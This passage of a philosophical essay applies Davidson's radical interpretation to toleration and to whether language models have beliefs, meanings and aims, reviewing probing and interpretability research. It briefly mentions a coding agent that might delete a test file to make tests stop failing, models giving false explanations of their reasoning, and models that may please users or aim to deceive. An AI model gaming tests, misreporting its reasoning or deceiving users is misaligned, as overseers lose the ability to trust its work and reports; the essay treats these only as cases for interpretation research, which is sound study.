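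Flowerree objects that this duty takes account only of the person we are interpreting. If a churchgoer says that the pastor has abused a teenager, other members of the church can be charitable to the pastor only by doubting the accuser. They may also suffer far more for offending a powerful man than for offending his accuser. Flowerree therefore expects powerful people to receive more than their share of charity.

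Instead, Flowerree thinks that interpreters should aim at justice, which means noticing everything that matters morally, including the risks to third parties. On this view, people with power should read first-hand accounts by those without it and try to see things from their point of view before judging. Flowerree presents this as a sketch, and it doesn't tell the churchgoers whom to believe. But the objection is serious, and it applies to toleration too. If the British official had left the oracle alone, he would have been tolerant towards the people who consulted it, but the men it accused would have suffered as a result.

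Stevens defends a duty of charity in argument. When we argue with someone, we rely on her to take our reasons seriously, so we take unfair advantage of her if we don't try to do the same. But Stevens also describes two kinds of "toxic charity", which do moral harm and make it harder to learn from an argument.

Egocentric charity means looking for a version of the argument that the interpreter finds strong. Suppose the official decides that the oracle is really a clever way of calming quarrels. He may tolerate it for that reason, but he has replaced what the Azande believe with something he finds easier to accept. Emic charity means working out why the argument seems strong to the person making it. This avoids the distortion, but the official may treat belief in witches merely as a fact about the Azande and never ask whether they might be right about anything.

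Stevens recommends combining the two. The official should first work out how things look to the Azande, then consider whether any of their reasons are good reasons for him too. He might still reject witchcraft but come to think that British courts pay too little attention to the grudges behind a dispute. Toleration doesn't require this, since he could leave the oracle alone and still think of the Azande as specimens. But people who resent being merely tolerated may be complaining about that attitude.

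A demand for charity can also silence critics, because the better we make an argument look, the more obtuse its critic seems. Stevens cites Claire Lockard's claim that philosophers disproportionately demand charity from members of minorities who criticise mainstream views. Stevens also allows people to refuse charity when it would be dangerous, for example to a radical-right recruiter trying to immerse them in his worldview, or to someone whose outlook degrades them. People can refuse charity in such cases and still be tolerant. A woman can decline to see the world from a bigot's point of view, for example, and still defend his right to speak.

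### People judged beyond understanding

If we tolerated people only because charity let us interpret them, we would have no reason to tolerate anyone we couldn't interpret. Engagement goes beyond toleration because it involves trying to understand people, and McKinnon suggests that it may have a similar limit, since some people are too insane or too evil for others to comprehend. On Davidson's view, a creature that nobody could ever interpret would have no beliefs, and so none for us to tolerate.

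The people who decide that others are unintelligible are often in a poor position to judge. Flowerree points out that the powerful seldom suffer for misunderstanding the powerless, so they have little reason to improve the concepts they use. Clough notes that people use "crazy" to mean false, irrational, unintelligible, violent or mentally ill, and that this makes it even harder for people with mental illnesses to have their word taken seriously. Stevens accepts that two people could in principle have no common ground, but thinks that such cases are rare and that declaring one too early is dangerous.

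Davidson's principle offers some protection against this because it makes beliefs depend on what a fully informed interpreter could discover. One doctor's or policeman's failure to understand a man is therefore poor evidence that he has nothing to say. But a man whom the police have locked up needs protection before any interpreter is fully informed.

It would be safer not to make toleration depend on interpretation at all. A woman with advanced dementia may say things that nobody can follow, but still be calm when she arranges her spoons on the windowsill and frightened when a nurse puts them away. The nurse may dislike the clutter and be able to clear it up, but she has a good reason to leave the spoons alone even if she doesn't know what the woman believes about them.

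### Agents with alien values

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues for tolerance towards agents that might share very few of our values. Clippy is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and would turn everything else into paperclips if it could. Carlsmith wants humanity to be a species that aliens would not have to fear the way we fear such a machine.

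People who worry about AI often call a system "misaligned" if they would not trust it to reshape the universe according to its own values. Carlsmith points out that many humans are misaligned by this standard too. We already live among people whose values we would not want imposed on everyone, and our ethical and political traditions offer much advice on how to do so. Carlsmith groups the relevant ideas under niceness, liberalism and boundaries. They include caring about what others want and respecting what is theirs, and neither requires first finding that the others are mostly right.

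The paperclip maker is also a useful test of the arguments from charity. It would agree with us about nearly everything, including the strength of steel and where we keep it. It would be at least as rational as we are, and we could talk to it in English. Davidson's interpreter would have no trouble understanding exactly what it wanted, but we would still have to stop it from taking over the world's steel.

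Suppose astronomers discover a species that covers its own planet with what looks to us like rubbish. Nobody can translate its signals, but we could clean up the planet. If these creatures leave their neighbours alone, we have a reason to leave them alone too, even though we don't understand them.

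## Does a language model meet Davidson's conditions for having thoughts?

Carlsmith stipulates that his paperclip maker has beliefs and aims, but nobody can settle by stipulation whether a language model does. Language models are AI systems trained to continue text, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Davidson died before these systems existed, but he used the cases of animals, computers and an imaginary replica of himself to work out what anything needs in order to think.

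### The dog at the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, puts its paws on the oak and barks up at the branches. Malcolm pointed out that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? We could ask a person, but we can't seem to tell from anything the dog does. A belief about a tree, like one about milk in a fridge, also requires other beliefs, such as that trees grow or can burn, and it isn't clear that the dog has any such beliefs.

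This may show that the dog doesn't have our concept of a tree, but it could have a rougher one that covers tall things cats climb. To show that the dog has no beliefs at all, Davidson needed another argument, which he had already given in "Thought and Talk" (1975):

1. A creature has beliefs only if it understands that it can be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it needs the concept of belief, the idea that how it takes things to be may differ from how they are.
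3. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others has this concept.
4. So only a creature that interprets the speech of others has beliefs.

Davidson later used surprise to support the first step. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he sees that his belief was false. The man therefore has a belief about a belief.

An obvious objection is that Davidson's conditions are too strict. A dog that finds no cat in the tree can stop believing that the cat is there without ever thinking about its own beliefs. A one-year-old who looks for her toy under the wrong cushion seems to have a false belief, though it will be years before she can explain that somebody is mistaken. Davidson accepted that we can hardly avoid describing dogs and infants this way. He said that we have one vocabulary for mindless things and another for thinkers,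 but none for the stages in between. If so, that suggests thought comes in degrees rather than beginning with language. A machine that didn't meet Davidson's conditions might still have something like beliefs, as the dog probably does.

### Two creatures and a table

Davidson admitted in "Rational Animals" that he didn't know how to prove the third step, and he offered an analogy instead. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he could move and look again, the two lines of sight would meet at the object. He thought we get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, by triangulation, except that it takes two creatures who communicate with each other.

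Suppose a child is learning the word "table" from her mother. Their lines of sight meet at the table, so the word is about the table, just as "Gavagai" is about the rabbit. The mother's reactions also make it possible for the child to use the word incorrectly. If the child says "table" when she sees a bench, her mother shakes her head. If the child were alone, nothing would distinguish using the word correctly from using it however she felt inclined to.

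Davidson allowed that animals without language triangulate in a simple way, since they react to things and to one another's reactions. He thought triangulation was necessary for thought but not enough, because the creatures must also be able to recognise that they are reacting to the same thing. He believed they could do this only by talking.

Davidson also believed that having thoughts requires a certain kind of past. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), he imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write essays on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts or meant anything by the sounds he made. In Davidson's view, Swampman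 can't recognise the friends because he has never met them, and he can't mean what Davidson meant by "house" because he never learned the word from anyone.

This is hard to believe, since anyone who met Swampman would understand him at once. Davidson could answer that a fully informed interpreter would also know that Swampman's use of the word "house" had never been connected to houses. But this condition wouldn't exclude Swampman for long, because he would soon see plenty of houses and talk about them with other people.

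### What Turing's test leaves out

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if she can't tell which is which.

In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't think. He accepted that the interrogator could observe only outward behaviour, since that is all any interpreter has, but he thought the test showed her too little of it. If the machine types "It is raining", she knows what the sentence means in English. To find out whether the machine means anything by it, she would have to see how its use of the sentence is connected with rain. Davidson therefore wanted her to be able to watch the machine deal with the things around it, and to know something of its history.

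### Dennett's easier test

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett required much less than Davidson for something to have thoughts. He described three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. We could trace the currents in its circuits or study its program, but usually the only practical method is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its best move. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour it predicts well enough has beliefs and desires.

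This makes Dennett an interpretationist, like Davidson. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald give three tests of whether beliefs and desires explain behaviour well. The explanation should make accurate predictions, apply to many situations and be easy to use. We can easily say that an apple falls because it wants to, but this doesn't help us predict when it will fall, because we have no independent way to tell when it wants to. If we say that a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can also predict that she won't want more after her third cup.

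Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The full explanation of this answer involves billions of numbers inside the model, too many for anyone to work through by hand. We can predict most of the model's answers much more easily by assuming that it has some general beliefs about professors and believes Lu is one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists have good reason to say that language models have beliefs. They add that this doesn't make the models conscious, or even very clever, since many philosophers think that spiders have beliefs too.

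This is a good argument if Dennett is right. Lederman and Mahowald cite Davidson as an interpretationist too, but the argument wouldn't have persuaded him. He discussed an observer who explains the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The explanation works, but Davidson thought anyone who knew how missiles are built would explain the path by what the designers wanted. He also wouldn't have credited anything with beliefs about professors unless it could interpret speech and had the right connections with the world.

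### A board inside the machine

One reason for doubting that language models think is that their training rewards them only for predicting text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude from this that the models only predict text. A training goal shapes a system but doesn't fully describe what the system does. They add that developers train chatbots further, for instance to be helpful and honest.

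Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) discusses an experiment that illustrates the point. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

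When the researchers changed the internal activity that seemed to represent a particular square, the model began to predict moves that suited the altered board. This suggests that the model was using a representation of the board, and that the probe had not simply reconstructed one from traces of the moves. The model also did just as well on a quarter of the possible games that they had left out of its training. It does seem to keep track of a board, though later work suggests that it uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its next move, so it may not play the way a person would.

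Evidence like this matters most to philosophers who think that beliefs are inner representations. An interpretationist needs to know whether the model's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is still an open question. In its favour, they mention coding agents, which are language models that can open files and run programs. These agents make plans, carry them out over many steps and change them when a test fails. On the other hand, users set the agents' goals, and the agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. (This is less true than it was, because some systems now keep notes between sessions.)

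Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a request can make a model behave quite differently. They suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. They also suggest that the agents may all share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things they don't believe.

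The second suggestion is risky, because an interpreter could explain almost any answer by saying that the model was trying to please someone. The first fits Davidson's account better. The agent that plays chess and the one that writes poems would have different aims but agree about where Paris is and how bishops move. These shared beliefs may give an interpreter enough background to make sense of each conversation.

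### Marion Starlight

Since Davidson thought that beliefs and meanings are interdependent, we can also ask whether a language model's words mean anything. They could have meaning even if the model has no thoughts. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no thoughts about him.

Lederman and Mahowald first defend this comparison and then raise a problem for it. A language model writes new sentences, but it takes the words from human writing and combines them sensibly because that writing made sense. So its sentences can inherit their meaning from people. But this doesn't explain how new names get their meaning. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution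 and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from earlier texts if nobody had called him that before.

On the standard theory, a new name refers to someone because the person who introduces it intends it to. The simplest explanation of how "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre is therefore that the model intended it to. Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to him if a machine had produced the user's request at random, which counts against explaining the reference by the user's intentions instead. The name also can't refer to him just because readers can learn something from the text. If a species of frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before wet days, we could use the croaks to forecast the weather, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

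Wilson's rule for names suggests another explanation. A reader identifies Marion Starlight by looking for whoever makes most of the statements true, just as Charles's hearer identified Julius Caesar. If a name refers to someone because that person fits the statements best, it can refer without the model intending it to. But we would still have to explain why the model's statements mean anything, when the same words would mean nothing if the wind traced them in sand.

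Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its designers intended it to give true answers. He compares it to simpler systems. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but the name still refers to one of them because people set up the system to address particular customers. Similarly, the temperature a thermostat displays is true when the thermostat works as its makers intended. On this view, if a chance event produced an exact copy of ChatGPT that nobody had designed or trained, its sentences would mean no more than Swampman's.

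Lederman and Mahowald object to views of this kind. Suppose two teams build identical models, one to serve as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable various sentences are. It would be odd if only the first could produce meaningful text. In any case, Wheeler's account is about sentences, not thoughts, and nobody supposes that the thermostat believes it is warm.

### Is a bat stuck in the window?

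Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words have no meaning. In their example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she mistakes a baseball bat for the animal and means the animal, what she says is false, even if everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words need intentions like Sita's to have meaning, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language.

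They then argue that language models can't have such intentions. A model converts text into numbers and assigns the same numbers to "bat" whichever kind of bat the writer meant. In training, it learns which pieces of text tend to follow which. If people had used the same sentences with completely different meanings, the model would have turned out the same. So when a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, nothing determines which kind of bat it means. We take it to mean the animal because that makes the sentence true and useful, and we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it.

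The claim about numbers is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model then changes the numbers for each word many times based on the words around it. By the end, the numbers for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. The argument from training looks like the redescription fallacy, since the Othello model also learned only which moves tend to follow which.

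The point about identical training is harder to answer, because it shows that text alone doesn't determine what words are about, and Davidson would have agreed with that. But he also thought that Swampman, though physically identical to him, meant nothing by its words because it lacked the right history. Two identical models could likewise differ in what their words meant if people had written the training text for one about bats and the text for the other about something else.

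Davidson would also have questioned the order of the argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye look for intentions first and deny meaning because they find none. A radical interpreter can't discover what people intend to say before she has begun to work out what their words mean. She would ask the chatbot what bats eat and where they sleep, then choose the reading that made sense of its answers. If she may interpret Sita this way, we need a reason to call it pretence when she interprets a chatbot the same way.

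### Do false answers rule out charity?

Davidson's interpreter has to find a speaker mostly right and mostly consistent. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) argues that language models "hallucinate", or present false statements as facts, too often for this, so we can't interpret them as rational agents. He thinks the cause lies in their design, which represents the meanings of words but not whole statements that could be true or false.

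Mácha gives no figure for how often models are wrong. He mentions a proof that every language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, but that doesn't show that models are mostly wrong, since anyone with a single false belief is committed to endless others, as Jackman's example of John's dogs suggested. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Mácha is criticising, replies that people also give many wrong answers and that the models are consistently right on many subjects.

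Recognising a hallucination also requires a good deal of agreement. If a chatbot says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can call this false only if we take the chatbot to be talking about a person, a job and a university. It may then say that Lu's office is in Cambridge, which is what someone with that false belief would say. Lederman and Mahowald think that beliefs would stop explaining a model's answers if it contradicted itself about everything, but people who use chatbots every day don't find them nearly that inconsistent.

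A more serious problem is that a radical interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and it isn't clear that a language model holds any sentence true. It can write an equally confident essay for either side of a debate. So can a barrister, but we can also watch her when she isn't working. If she takes an umbrella when she goes out, she probably believes it will rain. We have no such evidence for a system that only produces text.

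### Cameras, files and robot arms

Many language models can now do more than exchange text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that take in both pictures and words and represent them in the same way, so that a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" have similar representations. They also describe PaLM-E, a Google system that combines a language model with a robot. When someone asks it for a bag of crisps from the counter, it finds and picks up the right bag. They conclude that even if text-only models can't represent the world, this would show little about systems with other kinds of input.

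Triangulation requires two creatures that react to the same thing and to each other, so a camera alone wouldn't meet Davidson's conditions. When a user uploads a photograph of a cat, she and the model both react to the photograph, but only she can go and look at the cat. A robot comes closer, because if it picks up the wrong bag and she says, "No, the blue one," it can put the bag back and try again. The bag is then the nearest shared cause of their reactions, and her correction makes it possible for the robot's choice to count as a mistake.

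Coding agents may meet the condition even better, at least when working with files. An agent and a programmer can both open the same file, change it and see the result. Suppose the agent writes, "I assumed the dates were in American format, but the test failed, so they must be European." It then rewrites the code, and the test passes. This is very like "I thought it was an oasis", which Davidson took as a sign that someone understands the difference between true and false belief. By rewriting the code, the agent also shows that it holds the new sentence true.

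The agent learned to write this way from programmers, but that doesn't show it is only copying them, since children also learn to say "I thought" from other people. We would have reason to dismiss such phrases if the agent used them at random, but when they regularly fit what it did before and what it does next, it is hard to see what else Davidson's interpreter could ask for, apart from a longer history.

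Even so, most of what an agent writes about isn't in its files. It may have encountered rain, for example, only through text. People also know about many things only from what others tell them, and they can still refer to those things, as we do when we talk about Aristotle. But Davidson thought that the words we learn this way depend on other words that we learned in the presence of the things they describe.

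Experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, suggest that a few such connections may help a model make many more. They gave GPT-3, a text-only model, some names of reddish colours along with the numbers that computers use to display them. It could then match names with numbers for blues, although none of the examples was blue. GPT-3 apparently already represented some of the relations between colours, so a few examples helped it place the others. The examples were numbers and not the colours themselves, but a robot with a camera could learn from real colours.

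By Davidson's standards, a text-only model probably has no thoughts, although its history with human writing makes it quite different from Swampman. An agent that works with other people on things they can all inspect has a much better claim to having thoughts, at least about those things.

### Do language models live in worlds of their own?

If language models think, they might use concepts that we don't have. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi comes close to saying this in a 2024 article. Fazi accepts that the models produce real language, and compares the process to Kant's account of how the mind combines separate impressions into a unified whole. But she thinks that because a language model has no senses, it puts together "a world" and not the world. It can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

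Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replies that Fazi's self-enclosed worlds amount to conceptual schemes, and that Davidson's argument against schemes applies to them. We could have reason to believe in such a world only if we couldn't translate what the model wrote, but we understand it easily, and language models are very good translators. We can also point out their mistakes, which we could do only if their words were mostly about the same things as ours.

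The calculations inside a model look alien, but Denson argues that they aren't a language, so there is nothing in them to translate. We understand a friend without expecting to translate the electrical activity in her brain.

This seems a good answer to Fazi, who agrees that the models produce real language. It won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think readers supply all the meaning. It also doesn't show that a model has no unfamiliar concepts, because Davidson allowed for local differences against a shared background. But evidence from inside the models mostly suggests that they share our concepts. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers who traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese.

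In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a long list of numbers. Each model encodes text differently, so one model can't use another's lists. The researchers trained a program to convert one model's lists into another's without ever showing it two lists for the same passage. The program learned to make the converted lists look like ones the second model would produce, and to get back roughly the original list when it converted there and back. For the best pairs of models, the converted lists had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. In some tests, the program correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled lists.

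This is a kind of translation without a dictionary, and it would hardly be possible if every model organised language in its own way. But the models may be alike simply because they all learned from human writing. The program is also in the same position as the person who knows that "Es regnet" goes with "Yağmur yağıyor" but not that both are about rain. The researchers could tell that a list was about rain only by connecting it with a text they could read.

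## How much charity should be used in reading the beliefs and aims of an AI system?

Suppose a coding agent deletes a test file. It may have mistaken the file for an old copy, or it may have wanted the tests to stop failing. Its developers need to know which, because correcting a false belief won't help if the problem is the agent's aim. They can ask this whether or not the agent has thoughts in Davidson's full sense. Like Davidson's interpreter, they have to work out beliefs and aims together, but they can also examine the system's internals.

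### A log of a machine's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets out a programme for answering such questions. Propositional interpretability means explaining what an AI system does in terms of its propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals.

Much of the research on the inner workings of language models has looked for concepts rather than beliefs or aims. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, broke down the activity of one of its models into 34 million features. One feature responds to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

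But finding that feature doesn't show what the model believes about the bridge. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, a system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we still wouldn't know whether the system believes it. A system that represents an earthquake in Tokyo may believe that one has happened, suppose it for the sake of argument, or want to cause one.

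Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of moving it there. A complete log is impossible because believing one thing commits a system to endlessly many other beliefs. The log would have to be limited to active or important attitudes, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

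Chalmers also allows attitudes in a looser sense, to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70.

Existing methods give only pieces of such a log. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found activity in the middle layers of a language model that helped it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". By changing the model there, they made it answer "Rome" and even advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when other researchers prompted an edited model with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could normally complete both sentences, so the editing seems to have changed something less than a belief.

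Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers warns that this text can be incomplete and inaccurate, even though it looks like a log of the model's thoughts in plain language. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often produced false explanations of why they had chosen an answer.

### Everything about Karl

Chalmers takes the basic idea from the American philosopher David Lewis, who replied to Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including everything that happens in his brain, and want to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson's interpreter can use only Karl's behaviour and surroundings.

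Researchers are nearly in this position with a language model, though Lewis didn't think anyone would ever be in it with a real Karl. They can read every number in the model, give it the same input a thousand times without it retaining anything from earlier attempts, and change one number to see what difference that makes.

Davidson could accept much of this as evidence. His fully informed interpreter knows what a speaker would do in every possible situation, whereas an actual interpreter can observe only a few. Researchers who understood a model's workings well enough could predict what it would do in situations nobody had tried. Davidson would deny only that a belief could consist in an inner state that would never show in anything the model did.

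Lewis had his own principle of charity. In his example, we are interpreting a man named Karl, and Lewis thought we should attribute to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. This is close to Grandy's principle of humanity. The difference from Davidson's principle matters for language models because developers choose the models' evidence.

### Four tests for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think behaviour tells us too little about what a model believes. To find out whether a person thinks rain is likelier than snow, we can offer her a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which she takes. A language model can't collect the dollar, and we have no reason to think it would want one. So they suggest looking for an internal mark by which the model distinguishes what it takes to be true from what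 it takes to be false. They propose four tests for such a mark, and a candidate can pass each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to be right, the mark mostly goes with true sentences.
2. Coherence: if the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and it treats different wordings of the same claim alike.
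3. Uniformity: the same mark works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on the mark in working out what to write.

Accuracy and coherence match the two halves of Davidson's charity, correspondence and coherence, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. They also limit which beliefs are assumed to be accurate, much as Davidson does. Someone interpreting a foreign speaker starts with beliefs about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, not beliefs about monetary policy. Researchers likewise have to start with settled facts, and can't use "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" to test whether they have located a model's beliefs. They can look for false beliefs only after that, just as Davidson's interpreter has to learn a speaker's word for rabbits before she can find him wrong about how rabbits reproduce.

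Davidson held that nothing could have beliefs without being largely right and largely coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein instead offer their tests as conditions under which it is useful to speak of beliefs in a language model, and they accept that models may have nothing that meets them. Their uniformity test has no counterpart in Davidson, who didn't care how a brain stored its beliefs. They include it because researchers who found a mark of belief that worked only for statements about cities would have to start again for every other subject.

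Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, as Lewis and Grandy would. They preferred accuracy because researchers can test it more easily, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones. But they admit that developers could deceive a model as Descartes's evil demon would, by controlling everything it reads. Suppose a model has read only texts that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A researcher who insisted on accuracy would take the answer "Rome" as a sign that she hadn't found the model's beliefs yet. If she asked what anyone would believe after reading those texts, she would expect that answer. The principle of humanity therefore seems the better guide for models trained on invented material, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness might be more useful in such cases.

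The test of use requires changing the model's internal activity. In one illustration, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the internal activity for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the pattern that marks falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on the activity they changed.

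### Penguins cannot fly

A probe's accuracy can mislead researchers who rely on it alone. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, like the one in the Othello experiment, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. It did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a "not". When they negated the statements from a set about common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give, even when they trained it on other negated sentences.

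Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They recorded the internal activity of several open models as they processed true and false statements on subjects such as cities and animals, both with and without "not". They found that the activity varied along two directions. One separated true statements from false ones whatever their form. The other did so too, but it reversed when a statement contained "not". With invented scores of 1 and −1, the pattern looks like this:

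| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained on only the first two kinds of statement cannot separate the two directions, so it may learn to rely on their sum. If it does, it will classify every plain statement correctly but have no basis for classifying statements that contain "not". Bürger and colleagues trained a new probe to use the general direction, and it told true statements from false ones about 94 per cent of the time.

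Davidson's interpreter looks for a speaker's word for "not" before his word for "rabbit", because she can't identify a belief without knowing what would contradict it. The failure of the earlier probe is good evidence that Davidson was right about this, since checking for coherence revealed a mistake that checking for accuracy had missed.

A probe could pass both tests and still have found only what the model represents as expert opinion. On any list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that experts accept, and what experts accept is fairly coherent. To distinguish the model's own beliefs from expert opinion, researchers would need cases in which the model had evidence that the experts were wrong.

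### Believing and accepting

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods like these can't replace the study of behaviour. One of their reasons draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. Suppose an engineer believes that a bridge will carry 20 tonnes but accepts, for safety, that it will carry only 10. While designing the bridge, she reasons as if the limit were 10. If a friend asks over lunch what the bridge could really carry, she says 20.

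A person's beliefs change with her evidence but stay much the same across settings, while what she accepts may change with what is at stake. To find out whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it, we therefore have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model responds. Training a probe on sentences that researchers have labelled true or false doesn't show which of these attitudes the probe detects.

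Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find only the concepts they look for. In work on Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether the researchers classified the game in terms of black and white or player and opponent. Charles Taylor similarly worried that anthropologists may stop too soon when their own categories seem to work.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to study how models behave in many settings and to use internal methods as well. They compare this to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that understanding the brain requires careful study of behaviour.

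Their argument is convincing against anyone who would rely on a probe and a list of facts, but it doesn't show that all the evidence has to come from behaviour. A researcher could run the same probe while varying the stakes. If the probe stopped marking "The bridge will carry only 10 tonnes" as true whenever nothing depended on the claim, she would have internal evidence that the model accepted it without believing it. She can also study the behaviour of coding agents, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein could still say in 2024 that models did no long-term planning.

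### A losing move

Knowing what a system believes doesn't tell us what it wants. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, having more true beliefs would help a model that aimed to deceive as much as one that aimed to tell the truth.

Suppose a chess player has three moves, which would give her a 90, a 50 and a 10 per cent chance of winning, and she picks the worst. If she reasons well, she must want to lose. But she may want to win and be perfectly anti-rational, always doing whatever is worst for her aims. Or she may make that move out of habit, whatever she wants. If she plays this way in every game, all three explanations predict every move she makes, so watching her longer won't help us choose between them.

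Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that this problem is completely general. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function, *R*, says how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, is a rule that turns values into behaviour, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if together they produce exactly what the agent does:

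*p*(*R*) = observed behaviour

For any planner *p*, we can define a reversed planner, −*p*, which treats every reward as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we now reverse the reward function as well, the two minus signs cancel:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = observed behaviour

For every account of what someone wants, an account on which she wants exactly the opposite fits her behaviour equally well. In fact, any reward function will fit, because we can always combine it with a planner that ignores it and lists what she does.

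Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the theorem applies equally to people who watch machines. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible loss. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a woman loves tea or hates it, and the best and worst outcomes for her differ by 2. If it pours a full cup, it may fall short of the best outcome by 2. If it pours half a cup, it falls short by 1 either way.

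### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, won't help here. FHI, the Oxford institute where Armstrong worked, summarised the finding by saying that a machine that favoured simple explanations would come to prefer simpler but incorrect ones.

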